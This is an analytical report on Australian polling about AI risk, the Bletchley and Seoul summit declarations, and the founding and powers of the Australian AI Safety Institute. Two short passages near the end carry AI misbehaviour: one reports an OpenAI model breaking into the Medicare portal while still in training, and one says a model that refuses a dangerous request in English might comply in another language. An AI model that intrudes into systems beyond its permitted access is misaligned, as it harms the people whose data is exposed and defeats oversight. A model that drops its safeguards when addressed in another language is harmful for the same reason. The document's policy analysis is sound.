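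The question didn't mention what a regulator would cost, which made it easy to agree to one. It also left out the option the government chose in 2025, relying on existing regulators. The result shows that people wanted someone to be in charge of AI, but not that they preferred a new body to the existing ones.

The university's second survey, in 2025, covered 933 people. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that 74% worried the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. When asked to choose, 72% said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to make sure AI is safe.

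In the same survey, four in five people would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This is better evidence than simple agreement, because people had to give something up. But no government can promise that a delay would reduce the risk that much, especially a government with no frontier developer to slow down. People were more divided when the benefits of AI were large. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and the other half either would accept it or weren't sure.

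Noetel's article reports a survey in which 94% of people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel then compared aviation's record with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and concluded that AI was at least 4,000 times riskier. That figure comes from his calculation rather than the survey, and it compares a verifiable count of deaths in plane crashes with a judgement about the chance of a catastrophe. His image of five airliners crashing every day is easier to picture, but it presents a small chance of an enormous disaster as a steady loss of life, which is a different kind of risk.

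According to Australians for AI Safety, 90% of people in the same survey said they would trust AI more if Australia had a safety institute. Noetel reported that about nine in ten said the same about mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Such uniform support suggests that people like safeguards in general, and it is little help to a minister choosing between them.

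### What people mean by trust

In a 2025 international study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, one-third of people in Australia trusted AI, 78% wanted stronger regulation and half had experienced or seen harm from AI, according to an advocates' press release published by EIN Presswire on 14 May 2025. About half (49%) accepted the use of AI in society, one of the lowest figures among the countries studied. More people thought AI systems were technically competent (54%) than safe and secure (41%).

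Other surveys give very different figures for trust. In a survey of 1,511 people by Australia's privacy regulator, only 4% felt they could trust AI companies, according to Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026). But in a Talbot Mills poll in January 2026, 60% of respondents said AI's answers were mostly or highly reliable.

These figures are compatible, since someone can rely on a chatbot for a recipe, doubt that its maker will prevent disasters and refuse to give that company any medical records. An advocate who says "Australians don't trust AI" could be referring to any of these kinds of trust, and they call for different policies.

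### The polls of 2026

The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, used its annual poll on Australia and the world to ask whether the potential benefits of AI to society outweighed the potential risks or the other way round. The institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% said the risks were greater and 34% said the benefits were, compared with 52% and 45% two years earlier. The 2026 poll questioned 2,013 people between 2 and 15 March, according to Property Update (2026).

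Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026), published on 16 November, reported that the institute's figure had since risen one point to 65%. The public had learned of OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal two months earlier, but Xinhua gave no interview dates, so the poll may not capture reactions to the breach. If it does, the breach changed few minds, because a one-point rise could easily be due to chance. Xinhua also reported on a survey in more than 30 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Australians were among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, and 76% expected it to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

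Talbot Mills asked a similar question about risks and benefits about six weeks before Lowy and got a noticeably different answer. It surveyed 2,010 adults online between 20 and 28 January, with quotas for age, gender and region. According to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% said the risks outweighed the benefits, 33% said the reverse and 21% were unsure.

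Much of the gap between Lowy's 64% and Talbot Mills's 46% may come from the unsure answers. Lowy reported only the two opposing views, which together covered 98% of people. If unsure people are left out, the share who thought the risks were greater is 58% in the Talbot Mills poll (46 ÷ (46 + 33)) and 65% in Lowy's (64 ÷ (64 + 34)). That narrows the gap from 18 points to 7, and the rest could come from differences in wording, timing or sampling. About a fifth of Australians may not have a settled view, and a question that pushes them to choose makes the public look more decided than it is.

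The Safe AI Campaign wrote in its summary that "most" people thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Its own figure of 46% doesn't support this, although Lowy's does.

### Strict rules or balanced rules?

Talbot Mills also asked about regulation in two steps, which showed how much the results depend on the answers offered. It first offered three approaches: strict rules that limit risk "even if it slows innovation", a balanced approach with clear rules that still allow innovation, and minimal rules. It then asked those who chose the balanced approach which way they leaned, even if only slightly.

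| Approach | First answer | After asking "balanced" people which way they leaned |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 36% | 69% |
| Balanced approach | 53% | Not offered |
| Minimal rules | 5% | 22% |
| Unsure | 5% | 9% |

When people who first chose a balanced approach had to pick a side, about three in five leaned towards strict rules, raising the total favouring strict rules by 33 points to 69%. An advocate can truthfully cite that total, and a technology company can truthfully say that most people prefer a balanced approach. Offering a balanced option suggests that people can have both protection and innovation without giving anything up, while the forced choice counts people with only a slight preference for strict rules as supporters.

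The safer conclusion is that few people want minimal rules, since only 22% did even after the second question. The Queensland survey also supports the forced-choice result, because 72% favoured managing risks over driving innovation, close to Talbot Mills's 69%. Support for strict rules also seems to have grown. In August 2025, only 28% chose them as their first answer, and the eight-point rise since then is unlikely to be due to chance.

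### Worries people name for themselves

When Talbot Mills asked people to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, 22% mentioned job losses, 15% misinformation, 15% privacy, and 11% crime. Another 10% mentioned loss of control, including fears of a takeover or a catastrophic error.

The pollster also showed people a list of 17 possible problems and asked how concerned they were about each. On this question, 68% were concerned about AI becoming conscious and escaping human control. The 58-point difference from the open question doesn't measure how many people got the worry from the list, because the open question allowed only one biggest risk, while the list let people be concerned about everything. Misinformation concerned 84% of people, and inequality, the least common worry, concerned 66%.

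Loss of control ranked fifth when people answered in their own words, but 16th among the 17 items on the list. One possible reason is that the item on the list also mentioned consciousness, and a person could fear that AI will escape control without expecting it to become conscious.

In the 2024 Queensland survey, people could choose three priorities for the government from a list, and preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" came first. That category is broad, ranging from a faulty medical device to human extinction. Together, the survey results suggest that a minority of Australians think of catastrophe unprompted, while many more take it seriously once someone raises it. Advocates can use the larger figure to show that the public would support action, but not that people are already asking for it.

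### Who paid for the surveys?

The two advocacy groups most active on catastrophic risk, Good Ancestors and Australians for AI Safety, have mostly cited surveys that other people ran, though some of those people are close allies. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which finances projects connected to the effective altruism movement, paid for the 2024 Queensland survey. Noetel, who led the 2025 survey, and his colleague Alexander Saeri argued for a strong safety institute in an Australians for AI Safety press release of 25 November 2025. The release used the survey's figures a day before its technical report was dated, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), which gives the report's date as 26 November.

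The Minderoo Foundation, a charity set up by the mining billionaires Andrew and Nicola Forrest, commissioned the Talbot Mills research, according to Stockhead's *Forrest vs Farquhar*. The foundation also runs the Safe AI Campaign, which wants clear, enforceable rules. Some of the survey questions seem likely to produce answers that favour the campaign. In one, people had to choose whether technology companies were probably putting guardrails in place or pursuing "profits at any cost", and 62% chose profits. Respondents who thought companies did some safety work but put profit first had no suitable answer.

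A sponsor's views don't always predict a poll's results. The Safe AI Campaign's poll found fewer people who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits than the Lowy Institute's did, although Lowy doesn't campaign for AI regulation. The campaign also published its questions and the answers that were less helpful to its case, so readers can check how the wording affected the results.

### Does AI affect how people vote?

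People who are concerned about AI won't necessarily vote on it. When Talbot Mills asked how important ten technology-related issues were to people personally, 68% said AI was very or moderately important. AI ranked eighth, behind most of the other issues on a list that included digital privacy, misinformation and genetic engineering, even though the list left out issues such as rent and hospitals.

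AI was not among the four most common answers when the Scanlon Foundation's 2026 survey on social cohesion asked more than 10,000 people to name the top issue. According to HeadTopics' *Scanlon Report Finds 59 Percent of Australians Want Lower Immigration*, 36% named the cost of living, followed by housing affordability (11%), other economic issues (10%) and immigration (9%).

People also pay little attention to AI policy. In January 2026, only 9% of respondents to the Talbot Mills poll had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, both announced in the previous two months. After reading a short description of the institute, 57% thought it would be effective. This was a first reaction to a favourable description, and criticism could easily change it.

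Australians for AI Safety tried to make AI an issue in the May 2025 election with its scorecard of candidates' policies, which it publicized a few days before the vote together with evidence that trust in AI had fallen to a record low. *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) reports that the scorecard gave the Greens a tick for supporting the campaign's policies, and gave both Labor and the Liberal–National opposition question marks. Voters who cared about AI safety therefore couldn't use it to choose between the two sides that could form a government, so AI safety probably had little effect on who won, and Labor's victory is weak evidence of whether voters supported its AI policy.

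The low priority voters give AI helps explain how the government could drop its mandatory guardrails seven months later, even though surveys showed large majorities for regulation. Ministers who expect few people to change their vote over AI are freer to follow advice from either industry or advocates.

### From low trust to an economic argument

Low trust is also the basis of the economic argument in Good Ancestors' white paper, that regulation would lead more people to use AI. Advocates made a version of this argument in March 2025, before the federal election, when they compared AI to aviation and said Australians were hesitant because the country hadn't built the systems to assure them that AI was safe (EIN Presswire, *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, 2025). In May, they cited the KPMG study in telling the new ministers that a safety institute and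 an AI Act would allow faster adoption.

The argument spread well beyond the small AI safety community. On 14 May 2026, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton attended a roundtable that the Minderoo Foundation had organized in Parliament House. Its report was titled *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026).

Earlier that month, the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank, published a survey of more than 2,300 people. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% said they would use AI more if there were strong rules. In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, Charlton praised the research and agreed that making AI safe would increase its use. But he was not persuaded that Australia needed the particular laws advocates wanted, and he defended the government's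 decision not to create a central AI regulator, which he argued would duplicate the work of existing regulators.

### Would regulation make people use AI more?

The 70% figure is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it measures what people say they would do. Respondents could each imagine "strong rules" they liked, and could easily say they would use AI more in circumstances that may never arise. The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Earning trust* divides the public into four groups, the largest of which, at 45%, is open to AI but waiting for clear safeguards. This group would have to change its behaviour for the argument to work, and the survey can't show whether it would.

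Fifth Quadrant, a market research company, drew the opposite conclusion from its survey of 1,000 Australians. It asked how much they trusted AI in ten everyday situations, from customer service to medical advice, and found that those who used AI trusted it more. In its view, using AI makes people trust it, and the 40% who had never used generative AI were sceptical because it was unfamiliar. If so, free training might increase adoption more than a new law would.

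But a link between use and trust at one point in time can't show which causes the other. Age could also explain part of the link. In the Talbot Mills poll, 77% of people under 30 used AI, compared with 27% of those aged 60 or over. Younger people were also more likely to think its answers were reliable (69% compared with 43%). Use and trust would therefore be correlated across the whole population even if neither affected the other.

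People's reasons for avoiding AI point to a different kind of regulation from the one that catastrophic-risk advocates usually want. In the 2025 Queensland survey, 57% named privacy as a barrier and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make AI. The Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), based on a study with Google, also lists worries about personal data as a barrier, along with a lack of training and skills. A stronger privacy law could address the most common objection, but testing whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon wouldn't, although it might still be worth doing. Many people have never heard of a safety institute, so having one can't reassure them.

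The Australian surveys didn't compare people's actual use of AI with and without new laws or safety audits, which would be better evidence. Researchers could compare the use of AI before and after a new law with its use over the same period in similar countries that didn't pass one. A bank could randomly offer some customers an AI service with an independent safety audit and others the same service without it, then see which group used it more.

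The economic argument is also risky for the advocates who use it. In the January 2026 Talbot Mills poll, 58% of Australians were already using AI for work or personal purposes, despite their doubts and without an AI Act. If use keeps growing, a minister persuaded that regulation is mainly a way to increase adoption could decide it is no longer necessary, even if the danger of a catastrophe has also grown.

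## Did Australia promise at the summits to create a safety institute?

Advocates also argued that Australia had already promised other governments a safety institute, though it had not done so explicitly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined a declaration of support for efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other institutions. The government could meet that commitment in several ways, but advocates could now quote the declaration to ministers.

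### What the governments signed

Ministers Richard Marles and Ed Husic represented Australia at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, according to FST Media's *Australia signs declaration at AI Safety Summit*. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their agenda included "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research", but they accepted that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances". The declaration, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), doesn't mention safety institutes.

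Ten of the countries and the EU went further in a smaller session with AI companies. They planned, "depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing", according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). That document is the British chair's summary of the session, and the leaders did not sign it.

In Seoul, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the declaration that advocates later quoted. In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". An annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), adds a "shared ambition to develop an international network".

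The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries agreed on a separate statement. They planned to share good practice "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The network began work in San Francisco that November. Its mission statement describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024), so Australia could become a founding member a year before it announced an institute.

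| Text | Date | Participants, all including Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joined in October 2024 |
| Chair's statement on safety testing | November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | No |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |
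| Network mission statement | 21 November 2024 | 9 countries and the European Commission | No |

These texts are political commitments, not treaties, so a government that ignores them risks embarrassment but not a court case. The governments expressed support, praise, plans and intentions, but they set no deadline for creating an institution and no penalty for failing to create one. When the ministers in Seoul referred to states' obligations, they meant existing ones, such as those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

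New Zealand had no representative at the Bletchley summit (RNZ, *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit*, 2023). When it joined the Bletchley Declaration a year later, its technology minister, Judith Collins, said that this and the Seoul Ministerial Statement confirmed the government's focus on responsible use of AI (Collins, in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*). New Zealand didn't sign the Seoul Declaration, so advocates there can't accuse their government of breaking it. They can quote a different sentence from the ministerial statement, in which ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models available in their countries. Australian advocates could use it too, and it supports a law on frontier AI more directly than anything in the Seoul Declaration.

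### Was Australia the only signatory that hadn't delivered?

In March 2025, shortly before the federal election, Australians for AI Safety claimed that participants in the Seoul summit had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes" and that Australia was the only signatory without one. In the group's press release on EIN Presswire, Greg Sadler called Australia "the only signatory that is yet to meet its obligations".

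The quotation omits the start of the original sentence, where the leaders only support efforts to create or expand institutions, and the end, where they allow for research programmes and other bodies, including supervisory ones. A country could therefore act on the full sentence without opening a safety institute.

The claim also leaves out Germany and Italy. Both signed the Seoul Declaration but took part in the network only through the EU, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a commentary by the American think tank IAPS. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) also describes them as potential rather than initial members. When the network met in Vancouver in mid-2025, the European Commission sent a representative, but Germany and Italy still had none of their own.

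Other signatories had done more. Britain launched its institute at the Bletchley summit. South Korea's president announced plans in Seoul for a Korean one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. By November 2024, Australia had an institute or a government office in the network, as did Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, the United States and the EU. By that measure, Australia was ahead of Germany and Italy.

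Sadler could reply that the EU signed the declaration in its own right and that its AI office also served Germany and Italy. That would support the narrower claim that Australia seems to have been the only signatory with neither its own safety institute nor a share in the EU's office. This would still have been uncomfortable for the government, but it wouldn't show that Australia was the only country to break a commitment.

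### How each side could defend its reading

Advocates can argue that leaders listed several kinds of institution so that each country would choose at least one. The declaration refers to the efforts "of the participants", which implies that each participant was making some. The British government, which hosted the summit jointly with South Korea, announced at the time in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* that the agreement would help to establish a network of "publicly backed AI Safety Institutes". Australia had also attended the earlier Bletchley summit, where governments planned to invest in testing. Ten months after Seoul, it still had no public body dedicated to testing frontier models.

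The government can point out that it never said it would create an institute. Soon after the summit, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced that Australia would join the network, "with the Department coordinating activities across our AI ecosystem". Australia then took part as announced. In 2025, it and Canada led the publication of the network's research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the department. Four Australian organizations, including CSIRO's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, also contributed to a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

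The government's reading fits the wording better. But "create or expand" still suggests something new or larger, and a department that coordinates existing researchers hasn't obviously created or expanded anything. Advocates could fairly have said that Australia had promised to support this work and had been slow to build a lasting institution for it.

### How a non-binding promise gives leverage

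Because of the Seoul Declaration, Good Ancestors could ask why Australia hadn't done what it had publicly supported, rather than having to persuade each new minister that governments should have safety institutes at all. That question is easier for journalists and crossbench senators to repeat because they don't need a view on how dangerous AI is.

The list of signatories also let advocates compare Australia with countries it usually regards as peers. Canada's and Singapore's institutes are harder for a minister to dismiss as something for countries with large AI companies than the American and British ones. Sadler's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published in The Strategist in April 2025, extended the comparison to national security. He argued that Australia shouldn't break commitments to partners such as Britain and South Korea while global norms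 were eroding, and noted that China had created an institute too.

A promise can be even more useful inside government, where it gives officials an argument for funding that a campaign group's letter doesn't. Suppose an official in the industry department wants money for a testing unit, and the finance department asks why Australia needs one now. The official can answer that the country's leaders have already endorsed this kind of work, and that the network holds meetings and joint tests to which Australia has to send qualified people.

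This kind of pressure is weak if few voters know about the promise, and exaggeration makes it weaker. An official who looked up the sentence would quickly have found the missing words, and might then have trusted the group less on other subjects. Sadler's word "obligations" was especially easy to rebut. An accurate quotation and the list of countries that had moved faster would have made nearly the same case.

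### Did ministers cite the promise when they acted?

There is little public evidence that Australia made such a promise. When Ayres and Charlton (2025) announced the institute in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they said it would work with the international network but didn't mention Seoul. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government said the institute would help ministers and regulators keep laws up to date. It again referred only to the network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Charlton spoke at length about the institute at the AI Safety Forum that July (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*). He described agreements signed in May with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise, and stressed cooperation between middle powers, but he didn't mention the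 Seoul declaration either.

The official list of the institute's functions came closer, since it included supporting Australia's commitments under international AI safety agreements, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety*. The institute's website cites a commitment made at Seoul "to advance the science of AI safety", not to create an institute. A law firm, HSF Kramer, explicitly compared the announcement with what other Seoul signatories had done.

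Ministers don't disclose all their reasons, and citing the declaration would have reminded people that they had taken 18 months to act. Officials may still have used it in private. But on the public evidence, membership of the network probably mattered more than the sentence advocates quoted, because it gave Australia regular work to do with foreign institutes, while the sentence was useful only as a reminder.

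### Paris, Delhi and a summit in Australia

Safety became less prominent at the later summits. The third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Australia signed its closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, said "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". Campaigners quoted him in the petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* and asked Australia's delegation to speak up for binding safety standards at the next summit, in Delhi in February 2026.

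Andrew Charlton had other priorities in Delhi. He planned to speak about giving workers a voice as employers adopt AI, and to promote Australia as a place to invest in AI infrastructure, according to the ministerial release reprinted in The Fiji Times' *Visit to India to promote Australia’s National AI Plan*. The release mentioned the safety institute as a way to work with "like-minded partners". The government doesn't seem to have minded the summit's broader agenda. Its ambassador for cyber affairs, Brendan Dowling, had said in April 2025 that he was excited about India's plans and hoped the summit would focus on development problems in poorer countries (Asianet Newsable's *Can India fix Global South's problems with AI?*).

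Good Ancestors' white paper proposed that Australia host a safety-focused summit after the one in Delhi. India had bid for the Delhi summit by sending the French hosts a proposal with possible dates, and it hoped to announce the result at the Paris summit, which its prime minister was co-chairing, according to Hindustan Times' *India looks to host 4th AI meet between Nov and Jan*. Australia would have needed a similar understanding with India, but the release on Charlton's trip didn't mention a bid.

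Hosts have influence because they choose the summit's theme and lead the negotiations over the text. Britain and South Korea used their summits to announce their own safety institutes. But they may have offered to host because they already cared about safety, so their example doesn't show that hosting would have made the Australian government care more. France and India used their influence as hosts to move the agenda away from safety. If Australia had hosted with the priorities Charlton took to Delhi, the summit might have been about jobs and data centres.

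The government's priorities had shifted by September 2026, when Anthony Albanese joined the leaders of Finland, Norway, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission in stating that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Information Age, *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*). He also called for a pact between the United States and China, similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In November, the foreign minister, Penny Wong, prepared to tell Parliament that the race to build frontier models must not "reward speed over prudence" (The News International, *Australia eyes AI as major foreign policy challenge to gobal democracy*).

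A government that talks like this would be a more plausible host for the summit Good Ancestors had in mind. It would still have to get the two main AI powers to agree, which Albanese has called "the big two giants" (Johnson 2026, *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race*). Of the five sets of commitments in the table, the Bletchley Declaration is the only one both powers joined, and it required very little of either.

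## How did Australia come to have an AI Safety Institute, and what can it do?

The Australian AI Safety Institute tests AI models, advises ministers and regulators, and works with similar bodies overseas. It cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. The government announced the institute in November 2025, after advocates had campaigned for more than two years. Its funding is about $7.5 million a year, far less than the British institute receives.

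### From an open letter to a budget request

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes soon after the Australian campaign's first open letter in July 2023, giving the campaign a model to point to. Australians for AI Safety (2024) called for a national institute in August 2024, during the Senate's inquiry into AI. It quoted experts who said that Australia had "yet to position itself to learn from and contribute to growing global efforts". They warned that people often learn only after something goes wrong, which would be too late with systems that might match human abilities. David Pocock, an independent senator on the inquiry's committee, recommended an institute when the committee reported in November 2024.

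In a January 2025 submission on the next federal budget, Good Ancestors asked the Treasury to fund an AI safety institute with $8 million to $50 million a year. Much of its case was economic. It cited a forecast that the world market for checking and assuring AI systems would reach $276 billion by 2030, and argued that Australia could win a share because of its record in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity. It also argued that an institute would speed up AI adoption by easing public fears, and cited an analysis by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, in which fast adoption would produce 156% more value a year by 2030 than slow adoption.

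Good Ancestors also argued in its submission that an institute would help supply the additional technical expertise that the royal commission into Robodebt had recommended for overseeing automated systems. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to unlawfully demand money from people on welfare.

Good Ancestors calculated that the institute would cost only 0.001% to 0.1% of the yearly benefits of faster adoption. The lower figure seems to come from dividing $8 million by $600 billion, the highest estimate of what AI could be worth each year, and the upper figure from dividing $50 million by $45 billion, the lowest estimate. But most of that value would come without an institute. The percentages make more sense as break-even points. A $50 million institute would pay for itself if it raised a yearly benefit of $45 billion by about 0.1%, which would be easy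 to achieve, provided that an institute raises adoption at all.

In March 2025, hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens signed a letter that asked for an institute and guardrails for high-risk AI. In April, Greg Sadler argued that the institute would be easier to get. Sadler wrote that an AI Act had merit but "might face a rocky political path". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had complained about Australia's proposed AI rules in a submission. In the same submission, it urged President Trump to take up another Australian technology law in trade disputes. Sadler thought an institute could protect Australian interests without these risks.

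Sadler also suggested calling the body a security institute, as Britain had just done with its own, because he considered AI's ability to help attackers or escape control a national security problem. The government kept the word "safety" and put the Institute in the industry department.

The campaign wrote to the new ministers, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, in May, and by November its request had support well outside the AI safety field. Australians for AI Safety listed the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Policy Design Institute, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia and the youth mental health group Prevention United among the groups that had called for an institute. In mid-November, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) recommended one in a report on AI investment written with the consulting firm Kearney. According to ATSE's *AI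 Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), the academy wanted the institute to research risks and support legislators and businesses.

These groups disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI. They probably found an institute easier to agree on because it would give campaigners public testing without putting new duties on businesses.

### The announcement of 25 November 2025

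Ayres and Charlton announced the Institute as part of the coming National AI Plan. Ayres said at the press conference that it would test and monitor AI models, work with researchers, and advise the government on gaps in its laws and abilities (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). He expected it to be running early in 2026. When a journalist asked about the budget, he left the figure to the Treasurer but promised that the Institute would "be funded to do its job properly".

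Most reactions were favourable. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called the Institute "an important first step" towards making AI models comply with Australian law, Information Age reported. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, said it didn't make up for Labor's "dithering", but he didn't oppose it.

The researchers who had campaigned for an institute gave it conditional praise. Michael Noetel wanted a leader focused on frontier AI and "with credibility in Silicon Valley", who could attract staff and negotiate with companies for access to their models. Alexander Saeri wanted it to have enough money for specialists and computing, and a mission centred on severe and catastrophic harm.

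### Why the government acted when it did

At the press conference, the ministers gave a reason that was not in their written announcement. Charlton said Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" and was now delivering. Ayres also described the institute as a commitment made in Seoul. They accepted the advocates' reading of the Seoul Declaration, although its text allowed other kinds of institution. Their remarks are better evidence than the written announcement that the promise mattered, but ministers have reason to present a new policy as a promise kept rather than a change of mind. The promise was also 18 months old, so it can't explain why the government acted in November.

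The budget calendar can explain the timing of the announcement. The ministers had said they would publish their AI plan by the end of the year, and the government updates its budget each December. Ayres said officials had spent the past few months preparing the Institute and that its funding would be in that update. The announcement also fell at the start of AI Week, when it would attract more attention from the industry.

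A third explanation is that the government was about to abandon the mandatory guardrails and needed something to offer in their place. Information Age was already reporting that ministers had dropped plans for an AI Act, and a week later the National AI Plan confirmed that the government would rely on existing laws. Charlton's case for the Institute also suited that decision, since he said that any rules made now would "unquestionably be out of date" within six or twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning. This argument supports choosing an institute over detailed rules in an act, but it is a weaker reason to have no act at all, because an act can leave the details to regulations, as Good Ancestors had told Charlton's office that July.

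The evidence that the government used the Institute as a substitute for an AI Act is circumstantial, but that explanation fits the sequence of events well. An institute could also support a policy of relying on existing regulators, because those regulators needed technical help. Sadler credited the "sustained effort" of the people who had signed letters and contacted politicians. They had made the proposal familiar and detailed by the time ministers wanted it. But they had asked for both an institute and an AI Act, and Sadler's argument that the institute carried less political risk may have made it easier for the government to choose the institute without the Act.

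### What the Institute does

The Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, not a separate agency. In a table for a Senate hearing, the department assigned the Institute's funding to its Technology and Digital Policy division. This arrangement needed no new law, so the Institute could start quickly, but a minister could also reorganize it without asking Parliament.

Kate Conroy, a philosopher and Royal Australian Air Force reservist, heads the Institute, according to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). The government seems to have filled the post well after it began recruiting the first staff, since a commentary in July 2026 still called the appointment of a general manager recent. The Institute doesn't give a headcount on its website. Its recruits from the British institute and Google DeepMind may give it some of the credibility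 with AI companies that Noetel wanted.

Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists three goals:

1. Analyse and test new AI models and applications.
2. Support regulators and agencies in responding to emerging risks and harms.
3. Shape the development, use and international governance of AI in Australia's interests.

In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources distinguished "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer trained it, from "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses the model. For example, a model's ability to find flaws in banking software would be an upstream risk, while a customer losing their savings because a criminal used that ability would be a downstream harm. The Institute studies upstream risks itself, but for downstream harms it mostly gathers information and helps the responsible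 regulators.

Suppose the Institute found that a popular chatbot gave customers false information about their right to a refund. It could send its results to the consumer regulator, which would decide whether to investigate the company under consumer law. If the regulator found that no law covered the problem, it could report the gap to the Institute, which could advise ministers to change the law. The Institute itself could not order the company to fix the chatbot.

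Failure First, a research project on how AI systems fail, points out that the Institute also can't require companies to give it a model before release. This may be its most important limitation. Testers with only the public version of a model can see how it behaves for customers, but they may not be able to switch off its safeguards to measure what it could do without them, or examine versions the company uses only internally. OpenAI's model was still in training when it broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, so tests of publicly available models couldn't have caught it.

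The Institute draws some of its expertise from technical partners in other agencies, including CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The National AI Centre turns the Institute's findings into advice for businesses.

### Tests and published work

Australia takes part in joint tests through the international network of safety institutes. Researchers in several countries test AI systems together and compare their methods, which can reveal when a result depends on how they ran the test. Four Australian organizations contributed to the test of AI agents, and the Institute also lists exercises on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and on how AI performs in different languages.

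Testing models in different languages is useful in Australia, where many people speak a language other than English at home. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in another language. Working with partners also lets a small institute learn testing methods that would take it years to develop alone.

But much of this experience came from outside the AI Safety Institute, and some of it is older than the Institute. The Gradient Institute, for example, took part in three exercises, all before the AI Safety Institute was running. The AI Safety Institute's website describes its publications as reports and exercises that "Australia has contributed to", without separating the Institute's own work from work that others did before it opened. Gradient's study of how groups of AI agents fail, the most substantial Australian government-funded research on the AI Safety Institute's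 themes, also came out before that Institute existed.

By mid-2026 the Institute had begun research with Gradient on interacting agents, alongside its alignment work with CSIRO. Its other research themes include how risks change as people and organizations use AI, and how to measure emerging risks better. The government promised in the National AI Plan that the Institute would publish safety research. Publishing tests of named models would let outsiders judge the Institute's technical work, which they can't do from a list of themes.

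### Agreements with AI companies and with Britain

The Institute says that it collaborates with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding. Such documents usually state each side's intentions and aren't legally enforceable, so a company that signs one could still withhold a model or delay a warning. The Institute's page doesn't name the companies or say whether they have agreed to early access, so it's unclear what the memorandums allow the Institute to test.

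On 25 May 2026, Charlton and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed an agreement in Canberra between their countries' institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes plans to share research findings and information on what frontier models can do, including in cyber attacks and defence, and to develop good practice in testing. The institutes may also exchange staff.

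Australia probably has more to gain from the agreement because the British institute is older and much larger. An Australian tester who spent a year in London could learn to run evaluations that nobody in Canberra had tried. But the department doesn't say that Britain will pass on everything it learns from companies, and Britain might be unable to share results that a company gave it in confidence.

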